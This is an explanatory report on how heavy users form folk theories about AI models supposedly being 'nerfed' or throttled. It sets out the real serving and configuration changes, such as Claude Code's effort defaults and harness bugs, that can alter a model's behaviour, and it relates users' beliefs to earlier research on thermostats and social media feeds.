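# How heavy users' folk theories of AI model behavior shape feedback, trust and lab decisions

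## What can change behind a model's name, and what is a folk theory?

People who use AI models every day often think that a model has become worse, and they come up with reasons for it. Some say the lab has secretly weakened the model. Others say the lab is saving on computing power, or has tuned the model for test scores in ways that make it worse at real work. Researchers call such informal explanations folk theories. These theories affect how people use a model and rate its answers, and labs read the complaints and train new models partly on the ratings. Judging a folk theory requires knowing what a lab can change without changing the model name that users see.

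A post from early September 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has the usual form. In *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, de6u99er wrote that Claude Opus, a large model from the company Anthropic, was becoming "dumber on complex tasks". De6u99er said that the model now failed at jobs it used to finish from a single prompt, edited unrelated files, and ignored the rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that programmers keep with a project. After these claims of decline, de6u99er offered two rival claims about the cause. Safety filters might be passing requests to cheaper models without notice, or Anthropic might be using less computation on each answer when demand was heavy. De6u99er gave a motive for the second, "to save money", and likened the result to shrinkflation, where a shop sells a smaller packet at the old price.

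Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and replies to the post treated them separately. One user said that Claude was working better than ever, and that an earlier slump had come from two conflicting CLAUDE.md files on the user's own machine. On that account, the decline was real but had a local cause and no motive. Another user agreed that the model had declined but took it for the "classic" weakening of an old model just before a new one comes out. A third doubted that anyone could measure such a decline, since the same model gives different answers to the same request. A careful comparison of old and new answers can establish a decline, but establishing the cause requires some knowledge of the lab's systems, and establishing the motive requires some knowledge of its deliberations.

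### What makes an explanation a folk theory

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) defines folk theories as intuitive, informal explanatory models, often partial and tacit, that people use to make sense of a technology and to guide what they do with it. Guiding action matters as much as explaining. For example, de6u99er had already begun moving work from Opus to Fable, a more expensive Anthropic model, and was asking what other people had switched to.

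"Folk" describes the kind of explanation, whatever the speaker's expertise. Lin points out that the same person, even a researcher, can hold both informal and technical accounts. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, summarizes her finding that Claude had moved from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once, and that it made more mistakes. Laurenzo measured these changes, but when she linked them to a reduction in the model's "thinking", she was making an inference about machinery she could not inspect. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed that inference.

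A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, and it need not explain any particular event. Lin cites research in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one, which is a mistaken mental model. It becomes a folk theory of decline when a user explains a week of bad answers by supposing that the lab has cut down the database. A rumor is an unconfirmed claim that passes from person to person. It may explain nothing, as with a rumored release date, whereas a folk theory always offers an explanation and one person can hold it for years without sharing it.

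A folk theory can be mistaken for a tested hypothesis when a number is attached to it. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. It called this proof that the model was "nerfed", users' word for a lab's weakening of a released model. VentureBeat reported that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, noticed that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which he thought could easily be noise. A test of the hypothesis would have used the same tasks both times, repeated them, and set in advance how large a drop would count.

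A folk theory may still be right, and its holder may know how weak the support is. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, Mun logadan (2026) grants that the new model is more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and complains only that it guesses at the user's intentions where the older ones would stop and ask. Mun logadan suggests this is because benchmarks contain self-contained tasks with a right answer, so selecting models by their benchmark scores favors bold assumptions over questions. The argument is coherent and could be tested, but Mun logadan put it under the heading "Baseless speculation".

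### Who the power users are

Most of the theories in circulation come from power users, people who use a model for hours on most days, usually for work, and compare notes with others online. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) contrasts them with "dabblers". Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week. That figure is the time the tool was running, including when it worked alone while the user did something else, so hands-on time may be much shorter.

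Spending is another measure of heavy use. Amplifying, a site that ranks coding agents, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, which says that business customers spent under $75 a month on average for each employee who did not use Claude Code. For the top 5% of those who did, the figure was about 20 times as much, or nearly $1,500. These heavy users have many past answers to compare with today's, and they run into faults that an occasional user would never see, such as one that appears only when a long session has been idle for an hour. They also see more bad answers simply because they get more answers, whether or not anything has changed.

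### From the user's screen to the answer

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes what happens when a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The program sends one request containing the message, the system prompt (standing instructions from the lab), descriptions of the available tools, the project's CLAUDE.md file, the conversation so far and any files in use. A server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The model runs these numbers through its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The output can include text for the programmer and tool calls, such as an instruction to open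 a file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out each call and sends the result back for another round.

The weights do not change while people use the model. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recalls Anthropic's repeated statements that it does not alter a released model's weights without giving it a new version number. However, the version behind an alias can change. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code users can choose either a full model name or an alias such as "opus", which refers to whichever version the company currently assigns to it.

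A model computes its answers from stored weights, and a lab can do this arithmetic more or less exactly. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits each. The simplest form rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of some step, so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the smaller version is cheaper to run and often faster. The rounding errors are small, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and in a long task one different choice leads to others. A lab that served a rounded copy could still truthfully say that it had not retrained the model. The software that does the arithmetic can also malfunction. Willison quotes Anthropic's notice that a faulty update to this software in August 2025 lowered the quality of some Opus 4.1 answers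 over 56.5 hours.

Sampling is the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Its best-known setting, temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 60% and 40%. Another common rule, top-p sampling, discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest. Raising either setting makes the text more varied, even with identical weights. Because tokens are drawn at random, one bad answer is weak evidence that anything has changed.

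Routing determines which model receives a request. A product can use one model name but send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one, or switch to a substitute when the usual model is overloaded. de6u99er's suspicion that requests silently fall back to cheaper models is a theory about routing. If it were correct, some of the answers would have come from another model, and the weights of Opus could be unchanged.

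The reasoning effort setting controls how much work the model does before it treats a task as finished. It is sent with the request, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. Hallie stresses that at low effort Claude not only spends less time thinking but also reads fewer files and checks less of its own work. In one of her illustrations, the higher setting produces about seven times as many tokens for the same prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because on high some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown medium to be slightly less intelligent and much quicker on most tasks. It reversed the change on April 7. The lower default does not explain every complaint from those weeks. Nolan quotes Dimitris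 Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" with effort set to the maximum.

Adding one line to the system prompt can do similar damage. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final reply. The company had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

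The rest of the harness can change too, including which tools the model has, how the program describes them, and what it does with their results. Context handling determines how much of the conversation goes into each new request. The model has no other record of the session, so it can't use anything the harness leaves out. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the program keep clearing it at every later turn. According to Anthropic, Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

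Safety filters check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A stricter filter can lead to a refusal where the user got an answer the day before. Lin distinguishes these filters from the caution a model learns in training, which is stored in the weights and which nobody can switch off separately.

Usage limits restrict how many answers a customer gets, not the answers themselves. They belong on the list because someone who runs out at eleven in the morning may finish the job with a weaker model. Also on March 26, an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, "to manage growing demand". VentureBeat reported that about 7% of users would reach limits they had not reached before. The context bug kept the system from reusing text it had already processed,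 and Anthropic believes this explains separate reports of allowances draining too fast. One fault thus produced two seemingly unrelated complaints in the same weeks as an openly announced cut.

### What a user can see

| Layer | In view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model name, usually with a version | Whether the name still stands for the same numbers |
| Numerical precision | Nothing | The rounding, and the software doing the arithmetic |
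| Sampling | Settings in some developer interfaces | The values used in chat products |
| Routing | A notice, if the product gives one | Which model answered, if it does not |
| Reasoning effort | The chosen level, where the product offers a choice | How the model responds to that level |
| System prompt | The text, where a lab publishes it | Unpublished wording and trial versions |
| Harness | Version number and release notes | Experiments running on some accounts |
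| Context handling | Some settings, such as when to condense a long session | What a given request left out |
| Safety filters | A refusal or a warning | The threshold that set it off |
| Usage limits | The remaining allowance, or a notice at the end of it | How the lab weighs each request |

Users can miss a change even when a lab discloses it. Anthropic announced the lower effort default in a dialog box inside Claude Code and in its release notes, yet many users told the company that it had not drawn attention to the change. Most stayed on medium even after it added more notices. In April 2026, according to Nolan, people on the Pro plan could not change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Anthropic raised the default with Opus 4.7, and its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* states that users who had never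 chosen a level would move to the new one automatically.

The display can also change when the model's work does not. Laurenzo and Cherny's dispute was partly about a setting that hides the model's reasoning. Cherny said that it affected only the display, not the reasoning. Logs that no longer contain the full reasoning are a doubtful measure of how much reasoning the model did.

Asking the model does not help much either. Axios reports that when the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude, it replied that Anthropic had made real configuration changes but that the talk of "secret nerfing" went too far. Though the reply was sensible enough, a model works from its training and the text it is given. Unless that text includes the serving records, the model cannot detect whether someone has rounded its weights or rerouted the previous request.

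### How human judgments become training

Users' opinions reach the weights only through training. A lab first trains a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and then on example instructions with good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The lab uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time. The lab then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the version it started with. Labs can add feedback signals from their products, such as thumbs up or down, choices between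 two answers, and retries. Lin emphasizes that these adjustments go into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A thumbs-down doesn't change the model the user is talking to and can affect only a later one. By then the reason for it has usually been lost, so the data looks the same whether the user rejected an answer because it was wrong or because they had read that the lab weakened the model.

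## How do people form theories about algorithms they cannot inspect?

Someone who marks down an answer because "they nerfed it" got that idea from bad answers, from other users, or from a general picture of how such systems work. Researchers studied this kind of reasoning long before chatbots existed, and one of the best-known early studies is about home thermostats.

### The thermostat as a gas pedal

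Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, asked how Americans believe their heating works. He interviewed people in Michigan, 12 of them at length about comfort and thermostats, and compared their accounts with hourly records of thermostat settings from houses in New Jersey. He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough, and the furnace always burns at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong because a furnace that burns at a constant rate takes just as long to bring a cold room to 68°F with the dial at 85 as at 68.

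Kempton estimated from his interviews and two small studies by other researchers that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. They could still run their heating sensibly. They turn the heat up in cold weather, which would be unnecessary with a perfect feedback system but helps in many real houses, where drafts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly. When they come home to a cold house, they set the dial high for a while. The air doesn't reach its usual temperature any sooner, but walls and clothing warm up more slowly than air, so extra-warm air makes people comfortable earlier. Valve theorists also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does, because a cooler house loses less heat. One informant's husband, who correctly understood the thermostat as a feedback device, wrongly insisted that reheating the house in the morning would use up all the fuel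 saved overnight.

Kempton may give the valve theory too much credit. A person who understands that a thermostat is a switch could also set it high for an hour after coming in, if they know that walls warm slowly. His behavioral evidence is also thin. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody moved the dial almost every waking hour, which fits the valve theory, but Kempton could not interview the residents and noted that they might have disagreed about the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* later used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats, where about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls. That fits the feedback theory, but people who never think about heating would also leave the controls alone.

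The interviews are better evidence, especially of how people protect a theory. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, called himself ignorant about thermostats and then gave a complete account of the valve theory. When Kempton questioned him, he recalled that his parents' furnace turned itself on and off at night, which a valve would not do. Bill decided some thermostats must be more sophisticated than others. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten the feedback idea and had probably gone back to his old habits.

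### What Facebook users thought they were seeing

Facebook's News Feed put far more people in Bill's position. An algorithm selects which of their friends' posts users see, and in the mid-2010s the page gave little sign of what the algorithm had left out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and income. Participants imagined that a friend had shared a public post and predicted whether it would appear in their feeds. From this and similar questions, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 40 did not know Facebook filtered the feed. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

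The researchers then used their own program, FeedVis, to show participants their feeds next to everything their friends had posted. Seven people had assumed that the friends who never appeared simply did not post. One had never seen a particular woman's posts and had concluded that the two of them weren't close. The participant was right that the posts were missing but wrong about the cause, and had given the friend a motive she did not have. Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or even angry when they saw the missing posts. By the end, more than half of the 40 appreciated the filter, often because much of what it hid did not interest them.

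Active users were more likely to know about the filter. Participants who knew about it visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others, and everyone who visited more than 20 times a day knew. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group also knew, and they could see from Facebook's own statistics how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. This suggests that heavy users can learn something true about a hidden system by comparing its outputs. However, the study had only 40 participants, and because it was not an experiment, people who already knew about the filter may have used the site more actively.

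A larger survey found much more awareness. Rader and Gray (2015) asked Facebook users whether the feed showed them every post their friends created, and analyzed their written explanations. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that 75% of the 464 respondents thought they were not seeing everything and only 8% thought they were. The samples differed, and the wording probably mattered too, because asking people whether they see every post hints that they may not, whereas the story about Sarah gives no such hint. Any survey that asked users whether a lab had secretly weakened its model would have the same problem.

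In a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), researchers sorted 40 users' explanations into ten folk theories. Many of the participants in the 2015 paper believed that interacting with a friend brought more of that friend's posts. Some liked posts only to keep seeing a friend's posts, and one deliberately ignored people to make their posts disappear. Eslami and colleagues also cite research on users who blocked new mothers for supposedly posting too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because they were popular with other users, so users were wrong to blame the mothers. Of the 30 participants who replied two to six months after the 2015 study, 21 said that they had begun trying to control what they saw, and 24 were as satisfied with the feed as before or more so. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

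### The algorithmic imaginary

Taina Bucher was more interested in what users' ideas about Facebook's algorithm led them to feel and do than in whether they understood it. Between October 2014 and June 2015 she searched Twitter for people talking about the algorithm, wrote to 47 of them, and held email interviews with the 25 who agreed. She uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, and for what those ideas make possible. The term is broader than "folk theory" because it includes expectations and moods as well as explanations.

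People mostly noticed the algorithm when it disappointed them. An engineer named Lucas tweeted that he was "pretty sure the Facebook algorithm is getting worse." He told Bucher that the same five or six stories had stayed at the top of his feed for hours. Users now make similar claims about AI models getting worse, also based on a run of poor results. Michael, a musician whose new album got little attention, suspected that Facebook showed only the posts that people had paid to promote. His theory also gave Facebook a motive. Bucher's interviews cannot show how common such suspicions were, because she looked for people who had already tweeted about the algorithm.

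Bucher also argues that these beliefs help shape the algorithm itself. Lucas believed that comments would spread a post, so he made a point of commenting on posts his friends cared about. Facebook's system learns from users' behavior and may treat such comments as a sign of interest. If it then shows the posts to more people, Lucas has evidence for his theory, and the system has learned partly from actions based on that theory. Bucher did not measure how the algorithm responded, so this loop is an inference from the way such systems learn. Rader and Gray had also pointed out that users' beliefs can affect how the whole system behaves.

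### When the platform changes

A theory can soon stop working because platforms change, and users get few clues about when or how. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users through seven weeks of online group activities and then interviewed them. DeVito chose this group because they had unusually strong reasons to care who saw their posts. For example, a change in how Facebook distributes posts could reveal to a person's family what the person had told only friends.

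DeVito defines a change as any difference that a user perceives and thinks may affect how they use the platform, whether or not the company altered anything. This makes sense in a study of behavior, because people adapt to what they believe has happened, but it means the findings can't show how often users were right. Real changes are hard to notice when they are small, unexpected or irrelevant to what the user is doing. Users also tend to treat a change in an algorithm as an act of the company as a whole, so they can easily go from "this works differently" to "they did this to us" without separate evidence about motive.

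Earlier work by DeVito and two colleagues shows that people can protest an algorithm on little evidence. They studied tweets responding to a 2016 BuzzFeed News report that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one. The researchers call the report false, but users had many theories about what the new algorithm would do and why it would ruin Twitter.

According to DeVito, people draw on sources inside the platform, such as their own experiments, and on outside sources, such as news reports. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, 15 participants knew about Facebook's filter. Twelve of them had noticed that some friends appeared much more than others, seven had reasoned that there were too many posts to show them all, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Some had learned in more than one way. Outside sources can also affect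 what people notice for themselves. One of Bucher's interviewees, a journalist named Rachel, learned of the algorithm from the *Washington Post* and then watched her feed more closely "to find signs of it". Similarly, a programmer who reads that a model has declined may go over the day's answers for mistakes.

The theories also differ in complexity. DeVito (2020), in *Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground*, the dissertation behind the later paper, distinguishes three levels. "Functional" theorists know that an algorithm exists and affects what they see, but not how. "North star" theorists explain everything by a single factor, such as what a person has read before. "Structural" theorists combine several factors, and some can say how one leads to another. When the platform seems to change, users may adapt, limit their use or leave. Their choice depends partly on the complexity of their theory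 and partly on what they take to be the platform's overall spirit, so one person may try to figure out a change that another sees as a betrayal.

### Theories about chatbots and image generators

Research on generative AI has found that people draw on similar sources. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it uses that knowledge, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect from it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them with familiar objects. Each method can mislead. For example, the term "machine learning" can easily suggest that a chatbot is learning from the conversation in progress, when its weights stay the same.

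Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, observed how 20 people explained the output of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Some built a general theory from the pictures, and others started with a general idea and applied it to the pictures. They also ascribed "mental states" to the model, which was rarer in research on feeds. Unlike a feed, which arranges things people have made, an image model seems to make things itself.

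A few minutes of video can affect which mental capacities people attribute to language models. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults with no specialized knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

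The result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. So how others describe a model can affect what people believe about it and how they use it, even when the model is the same. However, participants were not asked whether a model had gotten worse, and people who work with one all day may be harder to sway than the participants.

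Mistaken theories can cause practical problems. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied conversations from ChatGPT's first months and interviewed 19 users. They described five mental models, some of how ChatGPT produces an answer and some of how the service improves. Misunderstanding these processes made it harder for people to judge what was safe to tell the chatbot. Most did not know they could opt out of having their conversations used for training. People who don't know this are unlikely to know that their complaints and ratings may also affect a later model.

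People may trust a system more when they have a simple picture of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of what the paper calls third-party ecosystems, such as ChatGPT, than of first-party ones, such as Google's Gemini, and they trusted the third-party kind more. Knowledge does seem to improve people's judgment of what chatbots can do. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that students often overestimated chatbots, but those who knew more about how generative AI works made more accurate estimates.

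### People who use models a great deal

Few studies focus on heavy users, and those that do define them differently. In *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) screened 78 people and interviewed the seven who used language models for the widest range of tasks, including deciding what to wear and how to handle a quarrel. Five of the seven used the models daily. Some saw a model as rational and consistent, unlike a friend whose advice changes from day to day. Others saw it as an average decision-maker, good enough for social advice but too bland for research ideas.

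A user who expects consistent answers from a model may take an odd reply as a sign that something has changed, while a user who expects mediocre ones may shrug it off. Neither expectation is quite right. Sampling makes answers vary even when nothing has changed, and Lin lists the idea that a model gives "the average of the internet" among the common misconceptions. A model learns a range of possible continuations, and whether its answers are bland depends on the prompt, the settings and the choices of the company that built the product.

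Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models, mostly ChatGPT. They describe a cycle in which a failure, such as an invented fact, makes the user aware of a risk. The user checks answers more carefully or changes the prompts, then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, such as the time saved or the fear of falling behind colleagues. The next failure starts the cycle again. The researchers contrast this with older household technologies, which people eventually came to use in fixed ways. Users keep adjusting to language models because the models keep changing.

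This account helps explain why people can complain about a model for months and keep paying for it. These students kept using tools they distrusted because they felt they couldn't risk stopping, whereas many researchers had treated continued use as a sign of satisfaction.

When something goes wrong, users disagree about whom to blame. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers in which one was neutral and the other manipulated the user, for example by flattering them or steering them towards a purchase. Participants blamed the company, the model or the user, and often said that the blame was shared or unclear. *Discursively negotiating AI*, an analysis of social media posts, found that online communities also disagree about the chatbot itself, describing it as anything from a "creative partner" to a "technology of power". When a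 model seems to get worse, people who see it as a technology of power can readily attribute the change to a motive.

### What carries over from feeds to chatbots

The suspicion that a lab cuts computation at busy times resembles the valve theory of thermostats. A real setting, reasoning effort, does govern how much a model works on a task, but the user may be wrong about who changed it or whether anyone did. As with thermostats, a wrong theory can lead to a remedy that works. A programmer who blames throttling may open a new session in the evening and get a better answer because the new session doesn't include the earlier, confusing conversation. The programmer will probably take this as proof of throttling, just as a valve theorist who feels warm sooner takes it as proof that the furnace is working harder.

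Researchers can compare a social media feed with the posts it leaves out. Eslami and colleagues could show participants what the algorithm had hidden because those posts were still on friends' pages. Chatbots offer no such comparison, since nobody can look up how last month's model would have answered today's question.

Random variation makes matters worse, because each answer is only one of many that the same model might have given. Suppose a model completes a certain kind of task 90% of the time, with each attempt independent, and a programmer gives it 20 such tasks every working day. Five or more will fail on about one working day in 23, or roughly once a month, even if the model never changes.

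Users can also ask a chatbot about itself, which they cannot do with a feed. This blurs DeVito's distinction between inside and outside sources, because the answer comes through the product and looks like inside information but may only repeat news reports or forum posts. The conversational form can make the answer more convincing. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that a few natural-sounding replies are enough for people to start forming beliefs about a chatbot, because they converse with it as they do with other people.

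Kempton could compare his informants' theories with an expert account that covered everything a thermostat does. AI researchers know how they train and run a model but often cannot explain its behavior on a particular task, and they use folk theories too. Lin traces some of these to careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of large language models that included their size, their training data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with image compression. As people repeated these phrases without the arguments, the phrases became general accounts of what such models are. Lin also cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly describe models in human terms in their papers, and that news coverage amplifies this language. Users may therefore pick up a folk theory when they repeat an expert's phrase.

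None of these studies set out to examine beliefs about nerfing. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Lucas's complaint about Facebook, DeVito's work on perceived change and the graduate students' cycle of failure and adjustment. Interviews with a few dozen people also can't show how common a belief is, but a larger survey could. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, to group the metaphors into underlying theories in a sample of 1,547, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. A similar survey of power users could ask separately whether they think a model has declined, what they think caused the decline, and whether they think the lab intended it.

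## What do heavy users mean by nerfing, throttling and overfitting?

Heavy users who think a model has become worse usually blame nerfing, throttling or overfitting. Each term implies a cause that somebody could test for. If a lab is throttling a model to save computing power when demand is heavy, the model should do better at night, but if the lab has nerfed it by swapping in a weaker one, answers should be equally bad at all hours. Users often treat the terms as synonyms, so a bad answer at any hour seems to confirm whatever they already suspected.

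### Nerfing

The word "nerf" came to AI from video games, which took it from a brand of foam toy weapons. Raph Koster, who led the development of the early online role-playing game *Ultima Online*, recalls in *Nerfing* that his team reduced the power of swords, and players complained that they were hitting each other with "nerf swords". Players of other games adopted the word for any change that makes a weapon, character or ability weaker. According to Inverse's *How “nerf” and “buff” became the terms gamers can’t stop arguing about*, the word first appeared in *The New York Times* in 2002.

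Koster considers nerfs inevitable. Instead of weakening an overpowered weapon, designers could strengthen all the others, but that would take more work and leave the monsters too weak. Game players therefore understand why a weapon was nerfed, even when they hate the change. They can also easily see the effect, because the same sword needs more blows to kill the same monster.

AI users also use "nerfing" to mean deliberate weakening, but they attribute it to motives other than keeping a game balanced. In April 2026, Axios reported speculation that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic denied that computing constraints or Mythos had anything to do with its decision to lower Claude's default effort level.

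Other words for the same complaint have different implications. "Lazy" describes behavior, such as leaving half the code unwritten, and suggests that the model could still do the work. "Lobotomized" implies that someone has permanently removed an ability. The Chinese term 降智, "lowered intelligence", doesn't specify who lowered it or how.

The strictest version of the nerfing theory is that a lab has replaced a model's weights with weaker ones and kept the name. The decline should then begin on a particular date, last until the lab changes the weights again, and affect every product that uses the model, including the API, through which programmers send requests directly to the model. A looser version is that the lab has weakened a product built around the model, in which case API users should notice nothing. The Claude Code trouble of April 2026 fits the looser version, since Anthropic traced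 it to three product changes that did not affect the API.

Whether those changes included a nerf depends on the definition. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* quotes Boris Cherny as replying "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly nerfed Claude Code. Cherny said that the company had lowered the default effort because users complained that Claude used too many tokens, and that it had announced the change. Koster uses the word more broadly. He tells a player that a change in another game "was still a nerf" even though the developers had worked it neatly into the story. By that standard, lowering the default was a nerf, because Anthropic knowingly chose a setting that its own tests had shown to be slightly less intelligent. It was not a nerf in the sense most AI users intend, which includes secrecy and a hidden motive.

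An earlier dispute shows how a complaint and a denial can both be true. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post whose writer claimed that Claude had been "dumbed down" and suspected the "Web UI", the website where people chat with Claude. Alex Albert of Anthropic answered that the company had changed neither the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model nor its inference pipeline, the software that runs it, and that an investigation had found no widespread issues. His statement about the model and pipeline ruled out new weights but did not cover everything on the website, such as the system prompt.

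After similar complaints in April 2024, some users said that Claude's performance had returned to normal. A recovery like this counts against the strict theory, unless the lab quietly restored the old weights. A temporary fault or a run of bad luck would be a simpler explanation.

### Throttling

By throttling, users mean that a lab uses less computation on each answer to save money or cope with demand. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied this in April 2026, saying the company does not "degrade" its models to serve demand better. The theory is hard to assess because users apply the word to four mechanisms: lower numerical precision, less reasoning, routing to a smaller model, and tighter usage limits.

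Labs have a reason to lower a model's numerical precision, because the model then needs fewer chips. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertises that Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion weights, fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip when stored at 4 bits per weight. At 16 bits it would need three. If a lab served a lower-precision copy in place of the full version, users would get answers of about the usual length, perhaps faster, with somewhat more mistakes on all kinds of tasks. Answers would get worse at peak hours only if the lab kept both copies and switched to the lower-precision one when demand was high.

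Reduced reasoning is easier to recognize, because users can often reverse its effects by choosing a higher effort level. If a higher setting makes no difference, reduced effort is probably not the cause. VentureBeat lists several changes to default reasoning settings in early 2026. On February 9, Opus 4.6 switched by default to adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much reasoning it does for each request. On April 7, the default returned to high effort for several groups of customers, including Team and Enterprise plans. Two programmers on different plans could therefore get different amounts of reasoning from the same model at the same hour. None of these defaults depended on the time of day, so they cannot explain why a model would be worse in the morning than at night.

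Routing some requests to a smaller model should leave most answers as good as before but make some much weaker, perhaps in a different style or without knowledge that the larger model has. Lower precision would affect all the answers a little. The pattern also depends on how the router chooses. If it chooses by difficulty, a given question should go to the same model at any time of day. If safety filters pass requests to a cheaper model, as de6u99er suspected, weak answers should cluster around certain topics. Only a router that responds to demand would make answers worse at busy times.

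Usage limits do not affect the quality of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that users would go through their allowances faster on weekday mornings. It told VentureBeat that this change did not apply to Team and Enterprise customers and that it did not adjust the change for individual users. This was the only measure Anthropic had openly tied to peak hours. Although it could not make Claude's answers worse, it showed that the company was short of capacity and willing to ration it, and VentureBeat argues that this primed users to suspect hidden changes as well.

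A dispute about caching shows how easily people confuse cost with quality. A prompt cache stores the results of processing earlier text so that the server doesn't have to process it again at every turn. A user called seanGSISG analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that in early March Claude Code had begun keeping cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. A programmer who took a ten-minute break would then use up more of their allowance when they returned. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had made a change on March 6 but denied that it was a downgrade. He said that storing text for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the program reuses the text often enough. Cherny added that users who turned off telemetry, the reporting of usage data to Anthropic, could also get the five-minute setting, because turning it off disabled the company's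 experiments. So seanGSISG was right that something had changed, and the effect on total cost remained in dispute, but keeping text in the cache for less time does not make the model less capable.

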